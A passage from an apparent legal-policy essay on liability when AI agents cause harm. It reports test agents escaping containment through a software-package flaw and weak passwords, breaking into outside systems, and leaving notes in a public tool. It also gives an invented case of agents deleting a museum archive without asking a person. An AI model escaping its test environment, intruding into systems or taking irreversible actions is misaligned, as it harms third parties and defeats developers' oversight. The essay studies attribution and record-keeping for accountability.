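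Irregular, an outside partner, ran Anthropic's tests. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. If either company had checked, the intrusions would probably not have happened, so neither could easily escape liability under the but-for test. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to make repairs but does not settle who owes damages.

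As in the example of the ten trading firms, two companies that expect to share a loss may each do too little to prevent it. They can solve this with a contract that makes one of them responsible for checking, and liable for the whole loss if it doesn't. Business partners can easily arrange this, but owners whose agents meet by chance usually can't.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's tool for managing software packages, and that JFrog has since fixed it. To win a negligence case against JFrog, Hugging Face would have to show that a careful supplier would have found the flaw, and the flaw's existence alone does not prove this. The standard of care may rise, however, as AI makes such flaws easier to find. OpenAI's models found others in Artifactory during a later review.

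Strict liability would give suppliers more reason to look for flaws, but it would also make them pay for their customers' choices. JFrog sells its tool to many kinds of business. OpenAI chose to use the tool to help contain agents trained to break through barriers, and OpenAI, not JFrog, knew how much depended on it. If JFrog had to pay for the escape, it would probably raise its prices, including for customers who do nothing as risky.

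The owner of a poorly secured system may be a victim, a cause of harm to others, or both. Anthropic's models got into outside systems through basic weaknesses such as weak passwords, and many American courts reduce a victim's damages if the victim was careless too. California objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But a business needs a strong password anyway to keep out ordinary criminals, so it seems fair to reduce its damages for not having one. It would be much less fair to reduce them for lacking defences that only an unusually capable AI agent made necessary.

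OpenAI's agents also used a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a computing infrastructure company. Modal said the customer had left the system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face could argue that the customer was negligent, but the customer might reply that it could not have expected this use. Strict liability for everyone whose computer helps an attacker would cover a huge number of people, many with little money. They could improve their passwords but not control the agents, so the developer is a better target for strict liability.

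### Three agents and a deleted archive

Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so a court would not have to divide the damages among them. Dividing damages is harder when the agents belong to different firms.

In an invented example, a museum hires three firms that each use an AI agent, and together the agents cause a loss that none of them would have caused alone. The first agent reports in a shared channel that nobody has opened a folder of scanned photographs for a year. The second, which plans the museum's budget, adds the folder to a list of files that are no longer needed. The third has instructions to free up storage, so it deletes everything on the list. The museum has to spend $900,000 scanning the photographs again.

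If the firms were jointly and strictly liable, the museum could collect the full $900,000 from any one of them. Under negligence, its best case would probably be against the third firm, which could have kept a backup or made its agent ask a person before deleting anything. The second firm might also have been careless, because a file that nobody has opened recently may still be valuable. The first firm would probably owe nothing, since its agent only reported a fact.

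To win, the museum would need evidence of which agents acted and who ran them. It would also need records of the messages each agent received, the instructions it was following and the permissions it had. For a negligence claim, the museum would have to show what each firm knew about the danger, for example from earlier mistakes or tests.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, while agents with different goals can come into conflict or collude against someone else. The deletion looks like miscoordination, since all three firms were working for the museum. But the messages in the channel might look the same if the second firm had told its agent to delete a rival's files. The museum would need the agent's instructions to tell an accident from sabotage.

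*Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems* (Garry Gabison and Patrick Xian, 2025) analyses liability through the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent that carries it out. This fits the OpenAI case well, because the company set the task and controlled the test. It is less useful for the museum's loss, because the third firm delegated freeing up space to its own agent but had no authority over the agent that wrote the list. The museum was in some sense the principal of all three firms, and they could argue that it should have told them which files to keep.

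### What a log can and cannot prove

A *log* is a dated record of what a system did. A complete log in the museum case would show the report, the list and the deletion, in that order. It wouldn't show whether it was reasonable to trust the list, which depends on what the firms had agreed and what people in their business normally expect. From the log alone, the third agent would look most responsible because it acted last.

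The museum could try to find out how much each agent mattered by rerunning the events without that agent. AI models can respond differently to the same input, so an expert would need many runs. If the third agent deleted the folder in 90 of 100 runs with the second agent's list and in none without it, that would be good evidence that the list caused the deletion. The expert would need the same version of the model with the same settings, which the firm may no longer have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved, which is safer than leaving it in use and more useful to a future court than deleting it.

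Even with perfect reruns, a court would not know how to divide the loss. If removing any one of the three agents would have saved the folder, each agent was necessary for the full $900,000 loss. A court could order each firm to pay $300,000, but the log contains no evidence that their conduct was equally bad.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. This is strong evidence of what happened on Hugging Face's computers, but it can't show what OpenAI's staff had seen or ignored. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The two accounts may be compatible, but a court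 would want to see dated alerts from inside OpenAI.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated OpenAI's agents on its sites and found that they had possibly contributed to disruptions, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The agents' activity on the sites does not establish how much disruption they caused. Wikimedia also found that agents "likely operated by OpenAI" had left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, though this did not appear to lead to coordination. To show that such notes caused harm, a victim would have to prove that other agents had read them and behaved differently because of them.

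### Records that would help a court

If AI agents can't be reliably identified, a victim may not know whom to sue. In May 2026, someone attacked RubyGems, an online library of software packages, which had to stop accepting new users for a time. In September, outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Their clues included the letters "oai" in package and author names, and similarities to earlier activity that OpenAI had confirmed was its own. If the agents had left fewer clues, researchers might never have traced the attack to anyone.

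Alan Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared technical systems for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions, and detecting and repairing harm. One would give each agent an identity linked to a person or company that can be held responsible for the agent's actions. The identity would work like a car's number plate, which helps accident victims because the government keeps a register of owners. The next table shows what each kind of record would add.

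| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Which agent acted | Who must answer for it |
| Link to a person or company | Whom to sue | Whether they were careless |
| Log of actions and messages | What happened, and in what order | What would have happened otherwise |
| Instructions and permissions | Whether the agent went beyond its task | Whether the task itself was reasonable |
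| Saved model and settings | What the agent would have done in other circumstances | How to divide the loss |

These records would be most useful under strict liability, where the victim mainly has to prove which agents caused the harm and who owned them. A negligence claim also requires other evidence, much of which is in the owner's files.

An agent that escapes from a test may not identify itself to the systems it enters. Websites could limit what unidentified agents can do, but that would not stop one that breaks in. Investigators would then rely more on the developer's log, because they could match its times and addresses with those in the victim's log. An agent run privately on an openly downloadable model may have neither an identity nor a log.

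### Why the duty to keep records must come first

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and a coalition of other states wrote to the company about the attack. Forkast reports that they warned of sanctions if it did not preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Such demands can stop a company from destroying evidence, but they don't help if it never kept the relevant logs. They also don't guarantee quick answers. California says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents.

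A company that might be liable for negligence may prefer not to keep detailed logs. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and detailed logs would raise the victim's chance of winning from 20% to 60%. Keeping them would raise the company's expected damages from $10,000 to $30,000 a year, so it would save $20,000 a year by not keeping them, even if storage were free.

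A law could reverse this incentive by presuming a company liable if it failed to keep the required records. Without logs, the company in the example would then expect to pay $50,000 a year, so it would keep them if they cost less than $20,000. The EU directive already has a similar presumption for manufacturers that fail to disclose evidence. But it would be unfair to penalise a company for missing records unless the law specified beforehand what to record.

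The law would also have to specify how long companies must keep the records. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until late July. About four months passed before researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. A 30-day minimum would have let both companies delete the evidence before anyone knew to ask for it.

Keeping logs for longer also creates risks, because they may contain customers' private data or passwords that agents have taken. Anthropic withheld most of its test transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. A court could let experts examine such records confidentially, and a company could encrypt its most sensitive logs. The regulator would have to set rules for storage and access, but it could do so without predicting which agents would interact or what harm they would do.
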